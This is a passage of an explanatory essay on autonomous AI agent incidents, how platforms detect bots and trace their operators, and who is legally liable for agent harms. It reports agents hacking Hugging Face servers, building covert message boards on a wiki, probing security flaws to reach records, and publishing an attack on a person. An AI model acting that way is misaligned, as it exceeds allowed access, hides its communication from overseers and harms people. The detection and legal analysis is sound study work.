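The wiki story came out while people were still arguing about a more serious incident. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI software. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described this as an attack by "civilisations" of agents.

Some researchers see these incidents as early signs of a dangerous kind of independence. Thomas Larsen, one of the four who investigated the wiki, told Axios that the behaviour was "very obviously against lab intentions" and had come sooner than he expected. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries most about agents that create their own means of communication, because this helps them act as a group and could help them develop goals that nobody gave them. Agents on the wiki passed on what they had learned, so the thousands of mistakes the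 administrator was dealing with were connected.

Critics reply that people had set the agents' goals and had secured the systems badly. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, adding that they communicated because they "were rewarded for communicating with each other". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the Hugging Face break-in negligence. According to AFP, the AI researcher Gary Marcus accepted that the agents had done troubling things but argued that talk of civilisations risks turning an avoidable failure of security and governance into theatre.

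Misra is probably right about the general cause and too specific about the reward. Nothing public shows that OpenAI rewarded agents for communicating. More likely, OpenAI scored them on correct answers, and communicating helped them get more right. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or a test. If it was a test, the scores would not have changed the models, and the tendency to communicate must have come from earlier training.

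An agent can pursue a goal it was rewarded for and still act against its developer's wishes. A salesperson on commission who lies to customers is following the incentives, but the employer may still be appalled. The critics argue well against the idea that the agents had formed aims of their own, and no public evidence from these cases shows that they had. But the critics have not shown that the agents did what people wanted, and OpenAI itself says the agents did not.

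The two sides disagree more usefully about where these actions will happen next. If bad security is the whole explanation, well-built test environments should stop them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* offers some support for this view. It describes evaluations in which Claude attacked real systems after being told, wrongly, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. If Claude believed this, its attacks were not a decision to defy anyone.

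Other cases fit less well. Sabin (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that an agent asked only to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s ran into obstacles and began testing for security flaws as another way to get them. Jack Cable, who helped investigate such incidents, called the hacking "quite rudimentary" but found it worrying that it happened at all. MJ Rathbun was not in a test environment. Its operator had deliberately given it a blog and an account on a programming site, and it used both much as intended until somebody turned down its code. Better security would not have prevented that post, though an approval step might have.

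Experts also disagree about whether people will always be able to stop such agents. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, fears that an agent could move to hardware that its developer doesn't control. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, considers this unrealistic for now because the most capable models need huge data centres. His argument is less reassuring for open-weight models small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Nothing in the three cases suggests that an agent tried to move itself elsewhere.

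### Who is responsible under each reading

If the critics are right, each company is solely responsible for what its agents did, because it both developed and operated them. OpenAI chose the task, the time limits and the scoring, failed to keep its agents from writing to the web, and apparently did not notice for four weeks. Anthropic sent a model to random websites with instructions that did not mention forms. On this view, calling the agents rogue obscures the companies' part in these failures.

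If the main problem is the agents' independence, an operator can give reasonable instructions and still get a harmful act that was hard to foresee. That partly excuses the operator the first time, but the excuse gets weaker with every published case, because anyone who now leaves an agent unattended with permission to post knows roughly what can happen. The developer also bears more of the responsibility, since a model that tends to work around obstacles will do so for every operator who uses it.

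MJ Rathbun's operator bears responsibility under either reading. The operator could have asked to see posts before they went out, taken away the agent's access keys or switched off the machine, although a comment posted from the agent's account argued that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Legal liability is a separate matter, but the operator chose to leave the agent running for six days after the attack.

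Assigning a share of the blame to a developer would be harder, because the operator had switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. The operator has not said publicly which model wrote the attack. Shambaugh has found a few clues to the operator's location and background but decided not to publish them, to avoid starting a witch hunt.

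## Detecting agents and tying them to an owner

Scott Shambaugh knew from the start that an agent had written the attack on him, but its operator is still anonymous. Detecting that an agent runs an account is a separate task from finding out who is responsible for it. Investigators can look for signs of an agent in the account's text, its behaviour and its similarity to other accounts. Identifying the person or company responsible requires evidence linking them to the software, such as a server's address or a verified login.

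People are bad at detecting agents without help. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people recognised AI-written text 50 to 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

### Signals in the text

Some text detectors are classifiers that developers train on examples of human and AI writing. Others need no training and measure how predictable a text is to a language model. One of these, Fast-DetectGPT, calculates

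$$d = \frac{\sum_t (\ell_t - \mu_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \nu_t}}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token at position $t$, $\mu_t$ is the average value to expect there and $\nu_t$ is the variance. Language models tend to choose tokens that they rate as likely, so AI text should score higher.

The formula also shows why AI text is harder to detect in short posts. If AI text exceeds the expected value by a steady amount per token, the score grows with the square root of the length. A 400-token essay would then score about 4.5 times as high as a 20-token reply.

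In 2023, Yang and Menczer tested two AI-text detectors on the fox8 botnet. GPTZero, a commercial product, gave near-zero probabilities of AI authorship even for tweets in which ChatGPT identified itself as an AI. OpenAI's own classifier did better: a threshold on its average score over an account's tweets separated the fox8 bots fairly well from an equal number of human accounts. But the same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts (41%). Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the false alarms came from accounts with one or two very short tweets, and even "thank you" and "amen" scored above the threshold. OpenAI later withdrew the classifier.

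ChatGPT's refusals and the shared links had already exposed the accounts. Yang and Menczer suggested using links and other signs of coordination for detection, but they did not build and test a detector. Fox8 therefore shows that coordination can expose a botnet once a few of its members are known, which is easier than finding one with no known members.

Detectors have since improved. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had language models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, then trained classifiers on pairs of real and imitated messages. They tested the classifiers on fox8, which was not used in training. The scores below are AUC values. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI message or account higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5,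 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Detector | Single message | Whole account |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Binoculars, which also needs no training | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| OSM-Det, an earlier classifier for social media | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Trokhymovych and colleagues' best at account level | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Most of the improvement in classification comes from averaging over many messages. With 20 messages per account, the best classifier already reached about 0.97. A platform can therefore learn much more from an account's history than from a single reported post.

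The 0.99 figure is probably too optimistic for current bots. As Trokhymovych and colleagues point out, the fox8 bots used a 2023 model and were found because they revealed themselves. The human accounts in the comparison also came from older collections, with tweets written years before ChatGPT existed. A detector could therefore do well partly from differences in topic, since only the bots were discussing the cryptocurrencies of 2023.

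Disaster posts, the kind that the flood agent reads and writes, are among the hardest cases. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) collected 3,000 human posts from nine disasters and made three more versions of each, one proofread by AI and two written by AI from the same facts. OSM-Det flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones, so a flag was almost no evidence that AI had written a post. The best of 14 other combinations of method and model caught 3.6% of AI posts at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%.

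A version of OSM-Det retrained on disaster posts reached an AUC of 0.82, but much of the gain seems to have come from dataset quirks. In a narrower comparison of original human posts with factual AI posts, removing hashtags, links and similar markers lowered a retrained detector's score from 0.73 to 0.59.

Zhou and Zhan also distinguish whether AI wrote a message from whether the message is true. A resident of Jakarta might use a chatbot to translate a real call for help, and a person can type a false rumour without any AI. An emergency service that discarded everything a text detector flagged would lose some of the calls for help and keep many of the rumours.

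One improvement would be for detectors to return a third verdict, "not enough text", when a passage is too short to judge, as *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) proposes. The paper shows that a threshold chosen to flag 1% of human passages of 200 tokens can flag far more at 20 tokens, because the scores of human text vary more when it is short. Many social media posts would then go without an answer, but a single short reply often contains too little text to support one.

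### Signals in an account's behaviour

A detector can also use an account's profile, activity and posting times. Botometer, a well-known tool that uses more than 1,000 features of an account, detected almost none of the fox8 bots in 2023 because it was trained on older, simpler bots.

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines profile data, activity and the output of text detectors. It measures how regular an account's activity is by writing the account's history as a string of letters (O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply) and compressing the string like a computer file. If a bot keeps repeating "OPR", its string shrinks a lot, while a person's less regular history shrinks less.

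TRACE-Bot classified 98.46% of accounts correctly on the fox8 dataset and 97.50% on BotSim-24, which includes simulated bots. These are among the best published results. Without the numerical data on profiles and activity, the detector still caught as many fox8 bots, but the share of flagged accounts that were bots fell from 98% to 87%. The profile and activity data therefore helped mainly by preventing the detector from flagging people whose writing looked artificial.

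However, profile data alone did as well as the full TRACE-Bot system on fox8 and better on BotSim-24, where it reached 99%. This suggests the benchmarks are easy. If the bots in a dataset have distinctive profiles, a detector can score highly without learning anything about how agents behave. These results support the advice in a survey, *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), to be cautious about reported accuracies above 98%.

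Text and behaviour can also give conflicting evidence. On Moltbook, *The Moltbook Illusion* found no significant relationship between its timing measure and a separate check for promotional language and other signs of an owner's influence.

Platforms are much better placed than outsiders to detect agents by their behaviour, because they can see logins and connections as well as posts. Even a platform may struggle to detect an agent that shares an account with a person, because much of the account's behaviour is human.

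### Similarity across accounts

Comparing accounts can reveal a campaign even when each account in it looks ordinary. The comparison requires data on many accounts over the same period, and it can't find an agent working alone, such as the one that attacked Shambaugh.

Real campaigns rarely come with a list of members, so it is hard to know how many a detector has missed. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) addressed this by adding invented campaigns to a copy of real data from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They posted nothing to Telegram itself. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each caught only the kind of campaign they were designed for. A detector that compared the meaning of posts, even between English and Russian, found every loud campaign almost perfectly.

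The detector did poorly on quiet campaigns. An analyst who reviewed the ten channels it ranked most suspicious would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign. With a threshold low enough to catch 80% of one quiet campaign's members, the detector also flagged 17% of ordinary channels, and it flagged some groups of ordinary channels much more often than others.

| Ordinary channels | Wrongly flagged |
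|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Iranian-aligned | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

Some of these groups were very small (only eight channels were Israeli), and a different detector had the opposite bias, flagging 62.5% of the Israeli channels during a crisis. Detectors make these errors because channels that relay the same news agencies or share an outlook resemble one another even when nobody is coordinating them. Schroeder and colleagues describe the same problem with genuine grassroots movements, which also produce sudden bursts of similar messages. They also warn that people may accuse real users of being bots to discredit them, and an unreliable detector would make such accusations somewhat more credible.

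When Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran the campaigns in a fully simulated network, every detector failed. The simulated ordinary channels all used the same language model and were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones. Such similarity is a problem for researchers who test detectors in simulations, and it could become one on real platforms if more people have chatbots write their posts.

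### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector's accuracy says little about its flags until one knows how common agents are. If agents make up a share $b$ of accounts, and the detector catches a share $r$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of people, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, and its detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people.

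| | If 5% are agents | If 1% are agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flagged | 47,500 of 50,000 | 9,500 of 10,000 |
| People flagged | 19,000 of 950,000 | 19,800 of 990,000 |
| Flags that are right | 71% | 32% |

Both columns describe the same detector. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a similar example for essays, with a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human work. When half the essays come from AI, 95% of the flagged essays are AI-written. When only 1% come from AI, that share falls to 16%.

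Published accuracies need the same adjustment, because test sets usually contain a far higher share of bots than platforms do. Half the accounts in TRACE-Bot's fox8 test were bots. The results imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the human accounts, so on a platform where 1% of accounts are agents, only about 36% of its flags would be correct.

If the platform in the table automatically banned every flagged account, it would ban at least 19,000 people. If agents made up 1% of accounts, about two in three bans would hit a person. For 95% of bans to hit agents at that share, the detector could wrongly flag only about one person in 2,000, a fortieth of its current rate. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their models for automatic bans and that a person should review any punishment. Reviewing 29,300 flagged accounts for five minutes each would take about 2,400 hours,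 or a week's work for 60 people, which a large platform could afford.

A second test could also help. If another detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 96% of the accounts that both flagged would be agents. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both detectors may well wrongly flag someone who writes short posts in a second language. A better second step is to ask the account's owner for evidence, as Reddit does when it asks a person to confirm that they are present.

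Even a correct flag shows only that an agent runs the account. Flagging Peta Bencana's flood bot would be correct, but banning it would be a mistake.

### Tracing agents through public records

The best public evidence on finding owners comes from volunteers. The German wiki kept public logs of the internet addresses behind its edits and page views, and collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* explains how investigators used them. The edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which many companies rent, so their addresses alone did not identify the owner. But within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a visit from an address that OpenAI publicly lists for ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. The investigators counted 380,901 visits from these addresses in June alone.

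This pointed to OpenAI as the developer, but a customer could have been running OpenAI's models. To identify the operator, the investigators looked up other visitors' internet addresses in the public registry. Just before the agents stopped, the site had visits from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI, with browsing patterns that looked human. The scale of the activity also suggested that the operator was an AI company. OpenAI later confirmed that it was the operator.

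Axios reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to an agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. It began finding new sites within hours. Six groups used similar methods, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Standard as *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Some matched strings of text or usernames, and others looked for the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. One researcher counted 18 new sites and another group counted 23, but all agreed there were more than ten. Reuters could not check every claim. For most of the sites Axios described, the volunteers could read what the agents had written but had not connected the agents to any company.

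In the autumn, some of these volunteers, who call themselves the swarmchasers, followed agents that tried more than 2,600 times to get data from Amap, a Chinese map service. On a web page, they put text hidden from human visitors that invited agents to write to an inbox and asked which model they were. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that one answered "Claude (Anthropic)". After studying the agents' writing, the researchers thought this unlikely. More plausibly, the agents' instructions, written in the style of Anthropic's coding software, told them to use that name.

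The servers were better evidence than the agents' answers. TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* reports that all 17 message inboxes the researchers inspected led to Tencent's cloud in Hong Kong. Tencent then attributed the activity to external model testing and said it had found no confirmed intrusion. The models remain unidentified, so the volunteers learned more about the company than about the developer, the reverse of the wiki case.

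These investigations depended on old wikis and other sites whose records are public. On X or Instagram, only the platform can see the addresses, so outsiders need the platform's help or a mistake by the operator to find out who runs an account.

### Identifiers, signatures and proof of personhood

The alternative is for agents to carry evidence of their origin. An agent identifier is a lasting name or number that points to a record of who runs the agent and perhaps which model it uses. Anyone can copy an identifier, so a good scheme also gives each agent a secret key to prove its identity. This protection fails if the key leaks, as happened at Moltbook.

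A company that runs an agent can sign the agent's web requests so that sites can verify where they came from. The company keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software uses the secret key to compute a signature over parts of each request, such as the destination and the time, and the site checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025. Its signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's service, but not which customer sent the agent.

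To name the customer, someone has to check the operator's identity and attach the result to the agent. A platform could show the public a pseudonym and keep the real identity for serious complaints. This would hide the identity of a dissident who runs a bot from most people, but not from a government that can compel the platform to disclose it.

A personhood credential approaches the problem from the other side, by letting people prove that they are human without saying who they are. An issuer checks that somebody is a real person who has no credential yet, and the person's device stores a secret $k$. For each site $s$, the device calculates

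$$n = H(k, s)$$

where $H$ is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The device sends $n$ with a mathematical proof that it comes from a valid credential. The same person always gets the same number on one site, so the site can refuse a second account. Different sites receive different numbers and can't use them to compare notes.

| | Who issues it | What it proves | Cost to privacy | Use in 2026 | Why an operator in hiding avoids it |
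|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | An agent host, a developer or a register | Which agent acted, if its key is safe | Others can follow the agent from site to site | Separate schemes, such as Moltbook's own accounts | It collects all the agent's acts in one record |
| Signed request | The company that runs the agent | Whose software sent the request | Sites learn which service a user has chosen | Voluntary; ChatGPT's agent does it | A site can block everything with that signature |
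| Verified operator link | A platform or an identity service | Who answers for the agent | The operator gives up anonymity, at least to the issuer | X requires a link to a human-managed account, but relies on operators to declare their bots | It leads straight to them |
| Personhood credential | A government, company or other body that can check people | That a real person holds it | The issuer may handle identity papers or body scans | Reddit accepts World ID, among other checks, from suspicious accounts | Each account would need a different person |

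World ID, the best-known personhood scheme, usually relies on an iris scan. Privacy regulators in places including Spain and Hong Kong have ordered its operator to stop collecting scans. Like Reddit's check, a personhood credential can't show who writes the posts.

An influence campaign like Iran's would omit the identifiers and signatures unless a platform or a law required them. Both would help more with operators who are careless but not trying to hide. If the agents on the German wiki had signed their edits, the administrator could have learned on the first day whom to contact, instead of waiting 103 days.

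These credentials could also make detection more accurate. Suppose that on the platform with 1% agents, 80% of the people proved they were human and the detector examined only the remaining accounts. It would still catch 9,500 agents but would wrongly flag 3,960 people instead of 19,800, so about 71% of its flags would be correct. Those still at risk of false flags would include people who had refused a body scan or had good reason to stay anonymous. A platform that treated the missing credential as evidence against them would be punishing them for that choice.

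## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

Even if a harmed person knows who ran an agent, they need a legal rule that makes the operator or somebody else pay. Courts have decided few cases about agents, so the answer comes largely from older law and from scholars' proposals, mostly American. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of this literature, points out that the literature relies heavily on the common law, the judge-made law of countries such as the United States and Britain, and neglects other legal systems.

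### The chain of responsibility

In a hypothetical case, the operator of a free weather app tells an agent, "Promote my project." The agent runs on an agent host's servers, uses a model on the model developer's servers and has an account on a social platform. It finds a critical review of the app by Robin Marsh and posts a false claim that a competitor paid Marsh to write it. Marsh loses a client before the operator has read the post.

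| | Could have known | Could have prevented | Could have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How often the model invents accusations in tests | Trained the model against it, or added a filter | The operator's use of the model, but not the published post |
| Agent host | What the agent was doing, from its logs | Held back posts that accuse named people | The agent |
| Operator | The agent's instructions and permissions | Given a narrower goal, or approved each post | The agent, and the post by deleting it |
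| Platform | Little until Marsh complained | Little, apart from restricting automated accounts | The post and the account |

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) calls this the "many hands" problem, because several parties contribute to a harm and each may have some responsibility for it. Kolt suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In Marsh's case, the operator could have prevented the post most easily, by reading it first, but the developer probably has far more money. If resources alone determined liability, the richest company involved would have to pay even when a customer's carelessness caused the harm.

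### When nobody intended the act

A public figure who sues for defamation in the US must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If Marsh were a well-known politician, this would be hard to prove, because the operator hadn't seen the post and the developer's staff had never heard of Marsh. The model wrote the accusation, but *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that current AI agents don't have intentions the way people do. Marsh might therefore lose, even though a human publicist who invented the same story would be liable.

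Ayres and Balkin propose two solutions, both of which the law already uses elsewhere. A court can presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or the court can ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Both solutions rest on the principle that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

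In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required proof of the speaker's state of mind because fear of punishment can stop people from saying things that are legal. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give programs the same protection, because programs don't fear punishment.

This argument is convincing about the program but less so about its operator, a person who may use the agent to write about politics. An operator who had to pay for every careless falsehood about a senator might tell the agent never to mention senators. Ayres and Balkin partly avoid this problem by keeping the ordinary rules, with some qualifications, for a person who reads a model's output and decides to publish it. Their standard would matter most in cases like Marsh's, where no person made that decision. Oddly, it would let a politician sue more easily over an agent's post than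 over the same post by a human.

Gervais and Nay (2026) reach a similar position in *The Phantom Agent*, arguing that legal intent has never been just a description of someone's state of mind. Courts convict corporations of crimes even though corporations have no minds. US law also enforces contracts that software makes without human review, because the decision to use the software counts as the intent. Gervais and Nay would attribute an agent's conduct to the people behind it rather than make the agent a legal person. Legal personhood would do little for Marsh anyway, since most agents that have tried to earn their own money have had almost none to pay damages with.

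### Four ways to bring the case

The obvious claim is defamation, which requires Marsh to show that the defendant published a false and damaging statement of fact about Marsh and was at fault. When the claimant is a private person, carelessness is generally enough. If the operator had approved the post without checking it, the fault would be fairly clear, because Ayres and Balkin expect people who publish a model's output to take reasonable steps to verify it. If the operator approved nothing, the operator was careless earlier, when they gave the agent a vague goal and let it post without any check. Courts need to recognise this earlier fault too, because otherwise operators would be less likely to be held liable if they never read their agents' posts.

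Ayres and Balkin discuss an early defamation suit against OpenAI. The radio host Mark Walters sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. An agent's public post would be harder to defend on those grounds, since readers may see no warning and may not know that a model wrote it.

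Marsh could also claim negligence, arguing that the operator owed a duty of care, breached it and caused foreseeable harm. US courts are often reluctant to let plaintiffs use negligence to get around the limits on defamation suits, so in this case it might only help to define fault. A rough test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who reasoned in 1947 that a precaution is required if

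$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose the agent posts 600 times a month. At ten seconds a post and $15 an hour, reading them all would cost $25. If one post in 10,000 made a false accusation, and each did $20,000 of damage, the expected harm would be $1,200 a month, so it would be negligent not to read them. Reading would cost more than it saved only if false accusations were rarer than one in 480,000 posts. Ten seconds isn't long enough to check an accusation, but it is long enough to notice one and hold it back. A filter that held back only posts about named people would be cheaper still.

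The law of principal and agent was written for human agents, who act on behalf of another person, the principal. Kolt notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs "at present" as instruments of their users, not as agents. Kolt therefore uses agency law as a guide to what the rules for AI agents might be.

Under the *Restatement*, a principal is liable for a wrongful act that falls within the agent's authority or that the principal later ratifies. Marsh's operator would argue that the instruction "promote my project" gave no authority to invent a bribe, and that any sensible publicist would have known this. But if the operator saw the post and left it up because it brought in downloads, a court might well treat that as ratification. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh left it running for six days after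 the criticism began, which raises a similar question about ratification.

Kolt quotes a warning that if liability depends on how much control a principal has, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their agents. Another rule in the *Restatement* largely prevents this by also making principals liable for their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Under a similar rule for AI, an operator who never looked at their agent's posts would be easier to sue.

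Product liability would let Marsh pursue the developer or the host. A product can be defective in its manufacture, its design or its warnings. Ayres and Balkin think a badly designed product is a better analogy for a language model than a reckless journalist is. They would require designers to choose training material carefully, test for and filter defamatory output, and keep updating the safeguards. Marsh's lawyers would look for a safer design that the developer could reasonably have used, such as one that checks for evidence before an agent accuses anybody. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, adds that inadequate training data could count as a manufacturing defect.

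A product liability claim faces two obstacles. Gervais and Nay explain that courts have traditionally treated software as information or a service, although some now examine AI systems as designed products, as in a wrongful death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. Product liability also mainly covers injuries and property damage, but Marsh has lost a client and a good reputation.

A host that advertised a specialist marketing agent might owe more care than one that offered a general assistant, since agency law requires more of agents with special skills. Kolt warns that this higher duty could lead large developers to avoid making specialist agents and leave them to smaller companies whose agents are less safe.

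### Foreseeability and strict liability

Operators often can't predict what an agent will do. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* questions whether small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risk, for instance when a prompt injection misleads their agent or an AI sales agent defames another company.

Negligence law generally requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not its details, so the operator in Marsh's case didn't have to predict an invented bribe. They only had to realise that an unsupervised agent promoting an app might post something false about a critic. After the attack on Shambaugh and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, that is not hard to foresee. This argument is weaker for prompt injection, because a bakery owner can't do much about a new kind of attack, whereas a developer or host may see it across thousands of customers and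 can fix it for all of them. Kolt doubts that foreseeability is a suitable limit on liability at all for systems this unpredictable.

Under strict liability, a defendant would have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution, and Marsh would not have to prove what went wrong inside a model. *Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, supports this rule where people use machines to replace human care, but favors negligence where the machine only assists someone who keeps control. On this view, an operator who let the agent post alone would face strict liability, while one who read every post would be liable only for negligence.

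The main objection is that strict liability would deter harmless and even valuable uses. Suppose a nonprofit's flood bot prevents $50,000 of damage a year and causes $2,000 of harm through mistaken warnings. The bot is well worth running, but the nonprofit would have to pay for the harm while residents received the benefit. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to other people. Insurance would make the nonprofit's costs more predictable, but it would still have to pay the premiums.

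A US Senate bill from December 2023, which Ayres and Balkin cite, suggests a compromise. It would have made defendants liable for securities law violations involving AI, without proof of intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violations. If a similar rule covered social bots and put the burden of proof on operators, Marsh wouldn't have to reconstruct the agent's decision, because the operator would have to produce evidence of approvals, filters or other precautions. The nonprofit could protect itself by taking reasonable care, which makes this rule a better fit for social bots than pure strict liability.

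### Amazon v. Perplexity

Other suits concern whether an agent may use a site at all. The most important is Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to Perplexity that Comet made shopping worse, put customers' data at risk and evaded identification. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

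Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under a Californian law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found that Perplexity probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and issued a preliminary injunction ordering it to stop while the case continued. The injunction was on hold during the appeal, according to Courthouse News' *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon*.

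On 4 August the federal appeals court for the western United States, the Ninth Circuit, overturned the injunction. Its decision depended on how Comet works. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person". It said the case differed from an earlier one in which it had held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook. It was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

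The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026) welcomes it in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, but notes that the court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims such as defamation and negligence). The court also said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users instead.

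A software industry group supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling created "profound uncertainty" about when the operator of an AI tool is responsible for what the tool does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

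Amazon then rewrote its complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version, filed on 21 September, accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse agent the evening before, citing its terms of use. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge dismissed parts of the new complaint but let claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. No court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity is liable.

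If courts applied the same reasoning to social bots, the answer could depend on whose computer contacts the platform. An OpenClaw agent on its owner's machine resembles Comet, so courts would probably treat the owner as the one accessing the site. An agent that acts from a host's servers, as on iLands, looks more like the Power Ventures case. This distinction would make little sense to Marsh, who would suffer the same harm either way.

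Platforms can also sue for breach of contract. In an earlier dispute over the data company hiQ's copying of public LinkedIn profiles, the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the anti-hacking law. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban, Ropes & Gray notes. A platform could make the same claim against someone who uses agents to run fake accounts, if it can find that person.

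Being abroad is not a complete defence either. On 3 December a New York federal judge allowed most of Reddit's suit to proceed against Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company accused of scraping data for Perplexity. Koenig (2026), in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*, reports that the judge also rejected the argument that Oxylabs has legitimate uses.

### Immunity for platforms, and its limits

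Marsh might prefer to sue the social platform, which has money and is easy to find. The suit would probably fail in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The accusation came from the operator's agent, so the platform would normally be immune even if it had ignored Marsh's complaints.

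Section 230 is a much weaker defence for a company whose own agent posts, because nobody else provided the information. The statute's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police had named an innocent person, Section 230 would have been a poor defence, because Anthropic's model wrote the tip during the company's own test.

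Developers and hosts that serve other operators fall in between. Marsh would argue that the developer helped create the accusation because its model wrote it. The developer would reply that it supplied a neutral tool and that the operator's instructions produced the post. This reply is fairly strong if the operator asked for an attack on Marsh, but weak if the operator asked only for promotion and the model added the bribery accusation. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, argues that existing common law seems to support some kinds of liability for AI companies. It adds that Congress could block such claims, as it did for internet companies with Section 230, and that the threat of liability can deter reasonable designs as well as unreasonable ones.

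The Perplexity ruling wouldn't settle who is liable when an agent causes harm. A court could decide that an agent was the operator's tool for accessing a site and still find that the developer had helped write what the agent posted there.

### Missing operators, open models and groups of agents

If the operator is anonymous, Marsh can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the platform and the host to hand over their records. This works only if the records contain a real name, payment details or an address. Otherwise, Marsh's best option may be to sue the host. Ayres and Balkin argue that anyone who hosts an AI program for others must make it reasonably safe if a reasonable person would know that it could cause harm. A host that accepted anonymous customers and let their agents post without checks would struggle to meet that standard.

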